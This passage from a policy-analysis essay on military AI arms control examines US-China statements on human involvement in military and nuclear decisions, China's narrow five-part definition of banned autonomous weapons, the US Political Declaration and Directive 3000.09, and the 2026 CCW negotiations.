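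These rules would differ greatly in scope. The first would cover even a drone's choice of target. The third would apply only to the start of an operation, so a general who ordered an offensive could then let thousands of autonomous weapons find their own targets.

Bessent did not define "major", which might mean a large number of troops, a high risk of escalation or an attack on another great power. A cyberattack on an electricity grid could count as major because of its effects, even if no troops moved. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024. It covers a person who approves each attack, one who sets the rules a month earlier, and one who watches a screen with a few seconds to intervene. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

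The official Chinese account does not confirm it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article mentions neither military decisions nor any agreement about them. It uses the word "agreed" for another result of the meeting, a decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but on AI it reports only what Xi said the countries should do.

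The two sides even use different terms for the technology. In September, when Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, the White House said they had also settled on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent used that term in November, while Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence".

Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described but chosen to publish less of it, or he may have stated a general principle that Bessent presented as a military commitment. Either way, the understanding is weaker evidence of Chinese preferences than the 2024 statement, whose wording both governments accepted. It also shows some continuity on the American side, since an administration that rejected much of Biden's approach to AI still wanted credit for keeping humans involved. The administration's wording would cover a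 nuclear strike, which is a major military operation.

### Why false alarms favour restraint

Automated launch endangers the country that uses it mainly through false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

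A machine that fires on warning would usually be responding to a false alarm, as a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. These numbers are invented, but they favor the machine. An average year would then have 0.001 real alarms and 0.1 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, 10 out of every 11 alarms would still be false.

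Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *B* what a state would save by firing before the enemy's missiles land, and *C* what it would lose by starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing on the alarm is worthwhile only if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*. With the original numbers, *B* would have to be 100 times as large as *C*, and with the better sensors 10 times. *B* is small for a state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack, so such a state has no reason to want automated launch even if its rival has it. This pattern is called Harmony in the model.

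If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that week at 1 in 10, an alarm from the original system would be about 98% likely to be real, and they would be tempted to fire. But the crisis itself might have produced their estimate, and sensors may give more false alarms when both sides have put their forces on alert. A human can at least ask whether the alarm makes sense, as Petrov did, while a machine could do so only if its designers had foreseen the question.

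### The pressure to automate

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the American and Russian heartlands, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take less than half as long. Detection, assessment and communication take up most of this time, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that newer weapons were shortening the available time so much that the United States might need an AI-based system with predetermined responses that could detect an attack and direct the retaliation itself.

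Their proposal shows that the option has had some serious advocates, but the US government did not adopt it. The need is also less obvious than the flight times suggest. Speed matters most to a state that would lose its weapons or leaders by waiting, but such a state can instead put more missiles on submarines or let surviving officers act if its leaders are dead.

The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear launch in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. According to Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, leaders could activate Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a bunker. Soviet planners considered a version without the crew but rejected it. Although they feared a decapitating strike more than almost any government has, they still wanted people to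 make the final decision. One case cannot settle the matter, but it is better evidence of a preference than a public statement because the planners were choosing for themselves in secret.

AI developed for other purposes could increase fear of a first strike. Kimball's speech for the Arms Control Association quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which predicted in 2021 that AI would make finding and hitting military targets faster and more efficient. If the same methods could locate a government's mobile missiles or submarines, that government would have more to lose by waiting, and *B* would rise. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not provide a reliable disarming strike, but this is reassuring only if the government that feels threatened believes it.

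China is the most important case for this worry. Its policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, which in principle gives it time to absorb an attack and respond. But the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building the radars and satellites it would need to launch a counterattack before incoming missiles land. This posture gives Chinese commanders the same few minutes to decide that worry their American counterparts. It does not require automation, but the short time makes AI in the warning system more attractive.

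### Stability and the sceptics

Supporters of AI in the earlier steps say it can reduce the risk of war. A model that recognised sunlight on clouds would have prevented Petrov's false alarm. Better analysis could also help officers reach a sound judgement sooner, which would give a leader more time. Switzerland voted for Mexico's resolution but told the First Committee that the text should have said more about how AI might help prevent nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts.

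The Swiss delegate also briefly made the sceptics' case. His government thought one paragraph of the resolution mixed up the general weaknesses of digital systems with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Intruders and malfunctions threatened nuclear computers long before machine learning. And duty officers, commanders and a head of state would still have to accept a model's faulty estimate before anyone fired.

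Most of the following objections to using AI in nuclear warning come from Mennesson and Harjani's account for RSIS. There is little real data for training or testing a nuclear warning model, because no war has been fought with both sides using nuclear weapons. A model could therefore perform well in simulations and fail in an actual crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the model overlooked a particular threat, and the flaw might stay hidden until that threat appeared. People under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's, so the officers who are supposed to catch the model's mistakes could pass them on instead.

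The sceptics are right that an AI error is unlikely to lead directly to a launch while people make the decision. The indirect route is harder to dismiss, because a president with five minutes to decide can hardly re-examine the evidence and depends on what other people, or their software, have selected. No AI system is publicly known to have caused a nuclear false alarm, so the case for the danger rests on experience with older computers and with human behaviour. In the Arms Control Association speech, Kimball claimed that research points to greater instability from the "unconstrained" introduction of AI. A government could accept that claim and still think its own use of AI is well constrained.

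AI in sensing and assessment may prevent some false alarms and cause others, and nobody outside the system can tell which effect is larger. A government that trusts its engineers will see a benefit in this use of AI that it does not see in automated launch, and will resist a rule that limits both.

### What the two governments gave up

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have given up anything it wanted in 2024. The United States had already promised more to its allies, and there is no public sign that either government planned to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Strategic Command kept expanding its use of AI afterwards. Little is known about how China uses AI in its own system.

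China did give up a little diplomatic leverage, since it had withheld the statement for months and could perhaps have obtained something for it later. It lost that leverage by agreeing with Washington rather than by restraining a weapon, so the loss is little evidence of how much China wants the technology.

A promise that requires no sacrifice can still be sincere, and the lack of inspections in the 2024 agreement fits the Harmony pattern. Scharre and Lamberth doubted that an adversary could observe such a restriction, which should have worried a government that would keep to the limit only if its rival did. A government that preferred to keep humans in charge regardless had no need to worry, but one that attached no importance to the promise would not have worried either.

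The UN vote better indicates the limits of governments' willingness to accept restraint. When the proposed limit was extended from the launch decision to the whole command system, with published doctrines and reports to other states, the United States opposed it and China abstained. Because the resolution combined these demands with the language of disarmament, the votes do not show which part each government objected to most. A future vote on a text that required only human review of AI-generated warnings would be more informative, since that limit might slow a military somewhat without exposing its secrets.

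The Shenzhen understanding would require both countries to give up even less if it applies only to starting a major operation, since presidents and generals expect to make that decision themselves. The countries would begin to give up something of value if "involved" meant that a person had to approve each attack once the fighting had started, because the autonomous weapons they are both building would then be much less useful.

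## China's narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban

China supports a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States and Russia oppose. But it defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban might not cover anything an army would want to build. The definition is in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the CCW's group of governmental experts on these weapons.

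### The five characteristics

The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons:

- Lethality: the weapon has a "sufficient lethal payload" and the means to deliver it.
- Autonomy: there is an "absence of human intervention and control" during the entire process of carrying out a task.
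- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China suggested that states could work towards a legal instrument banning weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it does not forbid states to develop them.

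China's requirements for "acceptable" autonomous weapons are strict. People must control these weapons at all times and be able to suspend them at any moment. The weapons must also comply with the basic principles of international humanitarian law, which require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. An army that followed these requirements would have to give up any weapon it could not suspend. But China proposed an international prohibition only for weapons with all five characteristics, which would require very little of countries. It wanted each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons according to its national situation, so the stricter requirements would be voluntary.

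Even the voluntary rules might not cover some weapons. China argued that a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, no matter how autonomous it is, because its autonomy plays no part in killing. It also wanted the experts to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people. Each distinction is reasonable in itself, but could become a reason to exempt another group of weapons.

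### Four weapons under the definition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. One that chooses the target itself is lethal, but it does not meet the autonomy or termination tests if an operator can intervene and abort the attack. If it attacks only vehicles that match a stored profile, it is not indiscriminate either.

A drone swarm can come closer to the definition. Suppose a commander orders a swarm to attack artillery within a marked area and launches it without a radio link because the enemy would jam one. Nobody can recall the swarm, so it meets the termination test. It also meets the autonomy test if its "task" begins at launch, but not if the task includes the commander's planning. However, it attacks only one type of target in one area, so it would be hard to argue that it kills regardless of conditions, and it doesn't learn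 during the mission.

An automatic air-defence gun on a warship fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. Someone can still switch it off, and it fires only at objects with a particular speed and course. China might not count the gun as an autonomous weapon, since it is defensive, targets equipment and is arguably automatic rather than autonomous.

To meet all five tests, a machine would have to be something like an armed robot that cannot be stopped, teaches itself methods of killing that its makers did not foresee, and attacks everyone it encounters, including its owner's soldiers.

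The table assumes that the munition, the swarm and the gun can reliably recognise lawful targets.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human intervention | No way to stop it | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Meets all five tests | Meets the requirements for acceptable weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an abort command | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Swarm choosing targets in a set area, with no recall link | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | No | No | No |
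| Automatic air-defence gun | Yes | In automatic mode | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Robot built to meet every test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same robot with an abort function | Yes | Arguably | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If a weapon must meet all five tests to be banned, adding an abort function takes the robot out of the prohibited class, even though it would still attack everyone and still evolve. The owner need not intend to use the function. The function might not even have to work in battle, because the definition sets no standard of reliability and does not mention jamming.

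Existing weapons show that an operator can have an abort function but little control. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, found that operators of systems with automated targeting often have only a time-limited veto. Studies of air defence indicate that the operator's role has become smaller and more complex. An operator with a few seconds to press a button and little idea why the system chose its target could still terminate the operation, so the weapon would not be impossible to terminate, as China's definition requires.

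Outsiders may also be unable to classify a weapon. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had attacked retreating forces in Libya without direct human control. According to Bode and colleagues, the manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The same hardware might meet the autonomy test in one mode but not in another.

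The evolution test is similarly vague. A commenter on the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* wondered how it would apply to AI agents that have an external memory or learn from a few examples. Such agents can change their behaviour without anyone retraining the underlying model. China encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it recognised at least some of this vagueness.

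### Whether a weapon must meet all five tests

Most commentators treat the tests as cumulative, so that the ban covers only weapons that meet all five. The main evidence is that China suggested a legal instrument specifically for weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Five yes-or-no tests have 32 possible combinations of answers, and the cumulative reading prohibits only one of them. Gerald Mako adopts this reading in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) and concludes that China's position is comfortable and carries little risk.

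However, the same paper introduces its list of five characteristics with the words "should include but not limited to". Anand and Puscas (2023) drew attention to this wording in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The wording may mean that the list is only a starting point and that China would accept a wider prohibition.

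A longer list of tests could narrow China's proposed ban rather than widen it. If a weapon must meet every test, adding a sixth would leave one of 64 possible combinations of results prohibited, compared with one of 32 under five tests. Adding tests widens the ban only if some of them can make a weapon unacceptable without the others. Not every test can be sufficient by itself, because a ban based on lethality alone would cover every rifle.

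A better argument against the cumulative reading comes from the definition of acceptable weapons. China proposed only two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, but some weapons belong to neither if the tests are cumulative. The swarm without a recall link does not meet all five tests for unacceptable weapons, but it is not acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The robot with an abort function also belongs to neither class, because it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. If the two classes are meant to cover all autonomous weapons, any weapon that is not acceptable must be unacceptable, and states should prohibit the swarm too.

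A rule that every weapon must remain recallable would be a serious limit because it would take away part of the military advantage of autonomy. Autonomy is especially valuable to an army when the enemy can cut its communications, and China itself described the purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence on humans and outside resources and helping weapons survive on the battlefield.

The text does not rule out a ban on weapons with fewer than all five characteristics. It calls weapons with all five "clearly" anti-human, so having all five is sufficient for prohibition but not strictly necessary. Still, China has had years to explain that fewer would be enough. In May 2024 it told the United Nations (2024), for a report collecting governments' views, that it had proposed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons and was willing to keep exploring the issue. It did not offer to prohibit weapons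 with only three or four of them. It is therefore safer to assume that China has offered to ban only weapons with all five, although its wording would let it accept a broader ban without contradicting itself.

Other governments have proposed wider prohibitions. According to Anand and Puscas, a group including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines wanted to ban weapons designed to attack outside "meaningful human control", whether or not they evolve or kill indiscriminately. Finland, France, Germany and four other European states would prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The European proposal might allow the swarm, because a commander chose its area and targets, but the Argentine group's proposal would be less likely to. Both proposals also cover development, which China's delegation said in 2018 it did not want to ban.

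Existing law further reduces what China's ban would add. Anand and Puscas found that every proposal they compared opposed the use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that some governments thought the law already prohibited them. A weapon that kills regardless of its target cannot comply. On this view, weapons that meet all five tests are already unlawful to use, and a treaty that banned only their use would mainly make the prohibition explicit.

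### China's position from 2016 to 2025

China's original position was less narrow. Its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers, to "fill the legal gap". China doubted that these weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and said they could not make proportionate decisions. It warned that they would make war cheaper and more frequent. It also argued that national reviews of new weapons could not solve these problems, because the reviews differed from state to state and were not binding.

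China had not yet listed the five characteristics, but it already insisted that states agree on a definition before discussing much else. It rejected "meaningful human control" as too vague to define the human role. It also saw a military use for autonomous weapons in places contaminated by nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, defined AI weapons much more broadly. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary that defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon can do all this without being indiscriminate, impossible to stop or able to evolve. The dictionary was describing AI weapons in general rather than ones to ban, so the two definitions do not contradict each other. But the difference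 shows that many of the weapons that interested the PLA would fall outside the later diplomatic definition.

China listed the five characteristics in a position paper released in April 2018. The paper dropped China's earlier support for a binding protocol and called only for full consideration of how general legal norms applied. But a few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked for details, the delegation told them that it supported a ban on use but not on development or production (Wareham 2018, *Report on Activities*). Stop Killer Robots added China, with an asterisk, to its list of 26 countries in favour of a ban.

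On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took this as a sign that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building autonomous weapons. The contest did not violate the proposed ban, which covered use but not development. A swarm that its operators could switch off would also have fallen outside the five-part definition.

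China's next major statement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), dealt with military AI as a whole. China presented it at the CCW review conference that December. The paper called for weapons to be under human control and for efforts to ensure that humans could suspend them at any time. It also urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage. But it did not include the five characteristics or call for a ban.

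By then, Chinese military doctrine had moved in the opposite direction. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reports that the 2020 edition of a strategy text from China's National Defense University made AI and autonomy essential to its dominant model of future war. The 2021 position paper is compatible with this doctrine, since an army can automate a great deal and still keep a way to suspend its weapons. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* concludes that such position papers give little insight into the PLA's views.

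The 2022 working paper restored the five characteristics, which in 2018 had defined all lethal autonomous weapons, but used them to define only the unacceptable class. A weapon that lacked one of the characteristics was arguably outside the subject in 2018, but under the 2022 paper it could still be regulated. This was a small concession to states that wanted wider rules, although China left the regulation to national governments and added that its classification did not settle the definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

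In its 2024 submission, China told the United Nations that discussing autonomous weapons without "lethality" would complicate the issue and stall the talks. Austria objected in the same UN report that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death. Costa Rica objected that lethality depends on how an army uses a weapon rather than on its design.

China also attached a condition to its support for a treaty. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) favoured a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and expressed hope for early agreement on definitions and scope. According to the Lieber Institute, China repeated this position in almost the same words in October 2025. That November, 156 states in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging completion of the elements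 of an instrument, while China abstained and the United States and Russia voted against.

China's *Working paper* (2025), number 15 of that year's CCW meeting and dated 27 November, neither defines autonomous weapons nor calls for a ban. Most of it concerns the convention in general, including China's help with clearing landmines. On autonomous weapons, it supports further discussion by the expert group and "substantive progress as soon as possible". However, Mako found the five-part threshold in China's existing definition unchanged in the country's contributions to the 2025 expert sessions and saw no shift by early 2026.

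Evidence of what the PLA was developing in these later years is plentiful but imprecise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 AI-related Chinese defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024, a category much wider than autonomous weapons. Jinghan Zeng told a UK Parliament committee that China had invested heavily in autonomous weapons for the air, land, sea and space, but in answer to a question that also covered weapons merely assisted by AI. Lee reported in *Overtaking on the Curve* that most analysts thought the PLA was still far from any revolutionary use of AI. These sources establish a strong interest in military autonomy but do not describe anything like a robot that meets all five tests.

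### Why China might have chosen this definition

Kania suggested in 2018 that China might be deliberately ambiguous. This would let it appear to agree with the campaigners while remaining free to develop autonomous weapons, and put pressure on democratic rivals whose voters cared more about the issue. In the PLA's concept of "legal warfare", law is a means of restricting an opponent and winning the argument over who is in the right. A ban on weapons that nobody wants would serve both purposes while China gave up almost nothing.

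Much of the later record fits this explanation. China kept the definition narrow, refused to extend the ban to development, and made a treaty conditional on an agreement about definitions that it could help prevent. The explanation is weaker for 2016, because a government concerned only with keeping its options open had little reason to declare that autonomous weapons could not make proportionate decisions. Opponents could later quote that declaration against China's own weapons. China also gave up an easy chance to embarrass Washington in 2025, when it abstained instead of voting with the majority.

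China may also sincerely want to prohibit the weapons in its definition. Kania thought it unlikely that the PLA would release fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield. Its command culture favours centralised control, and commanders barely trust human subordinates to act on their own, let alone machines. The army also has to protect the Communist Party's rule, so a weapon that developed unexpected abilities would be alarming.

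Chinese sources offer some support for this view. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, found that Chinese military and academic writers actively debate the ethics of military AI and prioritize human control under the Party's leadership. They also found that China uses ambiguity to balance cooperation abroad with its own security, so both explanations may be right. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* cites Roberts and colleagues, who attributed China's support for restrictions to military officials' worries about using AI aggressively.

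A government that had no use for an unstoppable, indiscriminate machine would lose little by promising not to build one, yet China insists on the right to develop such weapons. A government with no use for them might still refuse because inspectors could not separate this research from ordinary work on AI, or because it feared that others would later broaden the definition. China may also want to be able to respond if a rival builds such a machine first. In that case, its restraint would depend at least partly on what others did.

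China's support for such a narrow ban, even if completely sincere, is little evidence that it would give up weapons that armies actually want. The robot is a case of Harmony, like automated nuclear launch. A government willing to renounce it might still keep a swarm it could recall, which endangers its owner much less and is more useful in battle. China's refusal to accept a general ban suggests that it would keep such a swarm, at least on the terms offered so far.

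*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) traces China's position to competing practices in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy. These practices produce different ideas about how much control humans should keep, and they influence the official position in conflicting ways. On this account, the definition need not reflect a single Chinese preference. Diplomats might want a treaty, for example, while officers and engineers want to protect their projects.

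Competition between institutions explains the events of April 2018 quite well. China released a paper that did not call for a binding protocol, then called for one within days, while its air force advertised a swarm contest. A careful plan to deceive would probably have been more consistent. But competition between institutions could also explain almost any later position, so the explanation is hard to test without records of the internal argument. There is also less to explain after 2022, when China's definition and its conditions for a treaty hardly changed.

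The Chinese delegates whom Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed did not consider their definition narrow, according to a passage reproduced in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. They thought weapons without any human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they meant this, they wanted to stop the United States from building such a weapon and were not offering to give up one of China's own.

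The definition might also be a first step towards consensus. Governments that cannot agree on every autonomous weapon might start with the worst ones. The blinding-laser protocol succeeded partly because it was narrow. Anand and Puscas placed China's paper within a two-tier approach, which prohibits some weapons and regulates the rest, and found that it was gaining widespread support. China's open-ended list and request for more specific criteria could be an invitation to bargain.

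If so, one would expect China to have widened its offer as other states moved towards the same structure. It did so slightly in 2022, when it extended national regulation to weapons outside the five-part definition, but Mako's review found no lower threshold for prohibition in the next three years. China also insisted on negotiating within the CCW, where American or Russian objections could block a treaty before China had to decide how much it would accept. It had a principled reason, since rules that excluded the major military powers might achieve little. But China abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution even though that resolution built on the CCW's work.

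## The US preference for rules of responsible use over a ban

The United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, even one as narrow as the one China proposes. It prefers that governments adopt voluntary rules for how their armed forces build, test and supervise AI. It proposed such rules in February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague and issued a revised version that November, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

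### What the Political Declaration requires

The declaration has ten measures for states. One is to adopt the principles, and another is to minimise unintended bias. The table groups the other eight.

| Subject | What states should do | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that they use AI lawfully | Each state judges its own weapons |
| Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | The officials may approve any weapon |
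| Design and testing | Give each system a well-defined use, keep auditable records and test it throughout its life | There is no common standard of testing |
| People | Take appropriate care, and train users to understand a system's limits | Nobody has to approve each attack |
| Safeguards | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by deactivating the system | Deactivation is only an example |

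Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the declaration measure by measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, who advised the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy, had helped develop the declaration. Steene and Jenks point out that "military AI capabilities" include payroll and promotion software as well as weapons. The declaration therefore opposes only unintended bias, since an army might deliberately set a promotion system to favour air-defence officers. Under the declaration, only a state's own defence staff need to be able to audit its records.

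The declaration prohibits no weapon and creates no legal obligation. A state that endorsed it could still field a drone swarm that nobody can recall. To follow the declaration, the state would have to have senior officials oversee the project, test the swarm, train its operators, and include a safeguard against failure. A timer that ended the mission might be enough of a safeguard.

Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* called the February version's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks. The criticism is fair if the aim is to limit which weapons armies can have. However, better testing and training could prevent accidents with many weapons that China's ban would not cover.

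These rules lower *s*, the harm a state risks to itself by using a technology. They leave the benefit of the technology and the gain from leading almost intact. A government could therefore endorse them even if it preferred racing over any mutual limit, so its endorsement is weak evidence of how it ranks the outcomes.

### Changes to the text and its support

The February text had twelve measures, and the November revision weakened it in at least three places. It removed the clause on human control of nuclear weapons. It also removed a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on taking care. The February text had told states to design systems they could disengage or deactivate, but the November text mentions this ability only as an example of a safeguard.

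The United States probably dropped the nuclear clause to attract more signatures. Most of the states it hoped to enlist have no nuclear weapons, so the clause would have required nothing of them. The United States still supported the promise and repeated it with Britain and France in 2025.

According to Steene and Jenks, 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. The State Department listed 58 by late November 2024. Neither China nor Russia is among them. Some online summaries wrongly include China, perhaps because it supported the Hague summit's general "call to action" on military AI, which is a separate document.

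The declaration has no expiry date, so Trump's return to office in 2025 did not automatically end the American endorsement. But the new administration has shown less interest in agreements of this kind. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit in the series that began in The Hague. Thirty-five of the 85 governments present signed a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing and training. The United States and China declined to sign.

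The American refusal is more surprising than China's. China had already declined the previous summit's document in Seoul, whereas the United States had spent three years asking other countries to accept similar commitments. The A Coruña text was neither a treaty nor a ban, so the United States could not have objected on those grounds. The Trump administration may dislike international statements about AI in general, or it may value responsible-use rules less than the Biden administration did. In either case, "the US preference" for such rules describes the Biden administration better than its successor.

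### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own rules are stronger because American forces have to follow them. The most important is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains that the first version followed a study of the Pentagon's past use of autonomy in weapons. The directive aimed to reduce unintended attacks and let personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

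This phrase sets a standard for designing and using weapons. It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each target. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander might exercise enough judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch, as long as the weapon then behaves as expected.

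To apply this standard, the directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Among other things, the officials check that a weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask its operator for instructions. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

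A review of this kind can stop a bad weapon, but the government that wants the weapon also conducts the review and can rewrite the rules without asking Congress or its allies. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua summary of a *Washington Post* report.

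The same article reports that while the directive was under revision, the CCW's expert group held its last session at the UN, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the final day, the American and Russian delegations pushed through extensive deletions from the group's draft text. They removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that states consider ethics when using them, and that a person review targets identified by AI before an attack. The meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

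Xinhua has an interest in a story that embarrasses Washington, but an American newspaper first reported it, after seeing documents and speaking to three people familiar with the talks. The newspaper found that several of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions in the Pentagon's own directive. If so, the United States refused to include some of its military's existing rules in an international text whose legal status was still undecided.

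This could mean that Washington objects only to international supervision, as it apparently does with nuclear command systems. It could also mean that the administration plans to relax the directive and does not want a UN text to constrain it. If the revised directive keeps the requirements for reliability and human review, the first explanation becomes more likely.

The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising around these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo that set the command's first deadlines two months later. It is supposed to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command is compatible with the directive, which was never meant to prevent such weapons. But once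 it exists, its officers will have a reason to oppose later limits, which could threaten their budgets and careers.

### The proposals before the Geneva conference

The expert group had worked since 2024 on elements for a possible instrument, under a mandate that left the instrument's legal form open. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of this text as it stood before the September deletions. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

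Support for a legally binding instrument was weaker among the countries most involved in these talks, according to figures from Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the campaign against autonomous weapons. Of the 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the expert group's session in March 2026, 13 supported such an instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Many of the 130 supporters that the campaign counts worldwide therefore have little to do with the detailed negotiations, and some may have no plans to build these weapons. Their support may be sincere, but they would give up less than the states that oppose a binding instrument.

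In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on binding rules, up from the 156 that had supported a similar resolution in committee a year earlier. The vote could not oblige the CCW to start negotiations.

Governments brought several incompatible plans to the review conference, which opened on 16 November. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland had called for experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, ABC News reported. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the positions of the chair and several large countries.

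| Plan | Task | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland and 49 other states | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days of meetings in 2027 | Binding |
| Chair of the conference | Negotiate a protocol | Two years | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Not reported | Open |
| United States | Continue work in the expert group | Five years | Non-binding |
| Outcome on 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument | Two years | Open |

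France and Germany supported two of these plans. They backed the Irish appeal for a strict negotiating mandate, then joined Britain in proposing to leave the legal form undecided. They may have wanted a treaty and offered the second plan as a compromise Washington could accept. But it also spared them from choosing between a treaty and their most powerful ally.

The American plan would have ruled out a binding result from the start and postponed any result until 2031. Edwards quotes the US working paper of 4 November, which argued that states could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them more easily as technology changed. The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with a five-year timetable, given that the 50 states thought they could draft a treaty in one year.

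Russia did not publish a position before the conference. A senior Western diplomat told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Advocacy groups blamed it more than any other country for the outcome.

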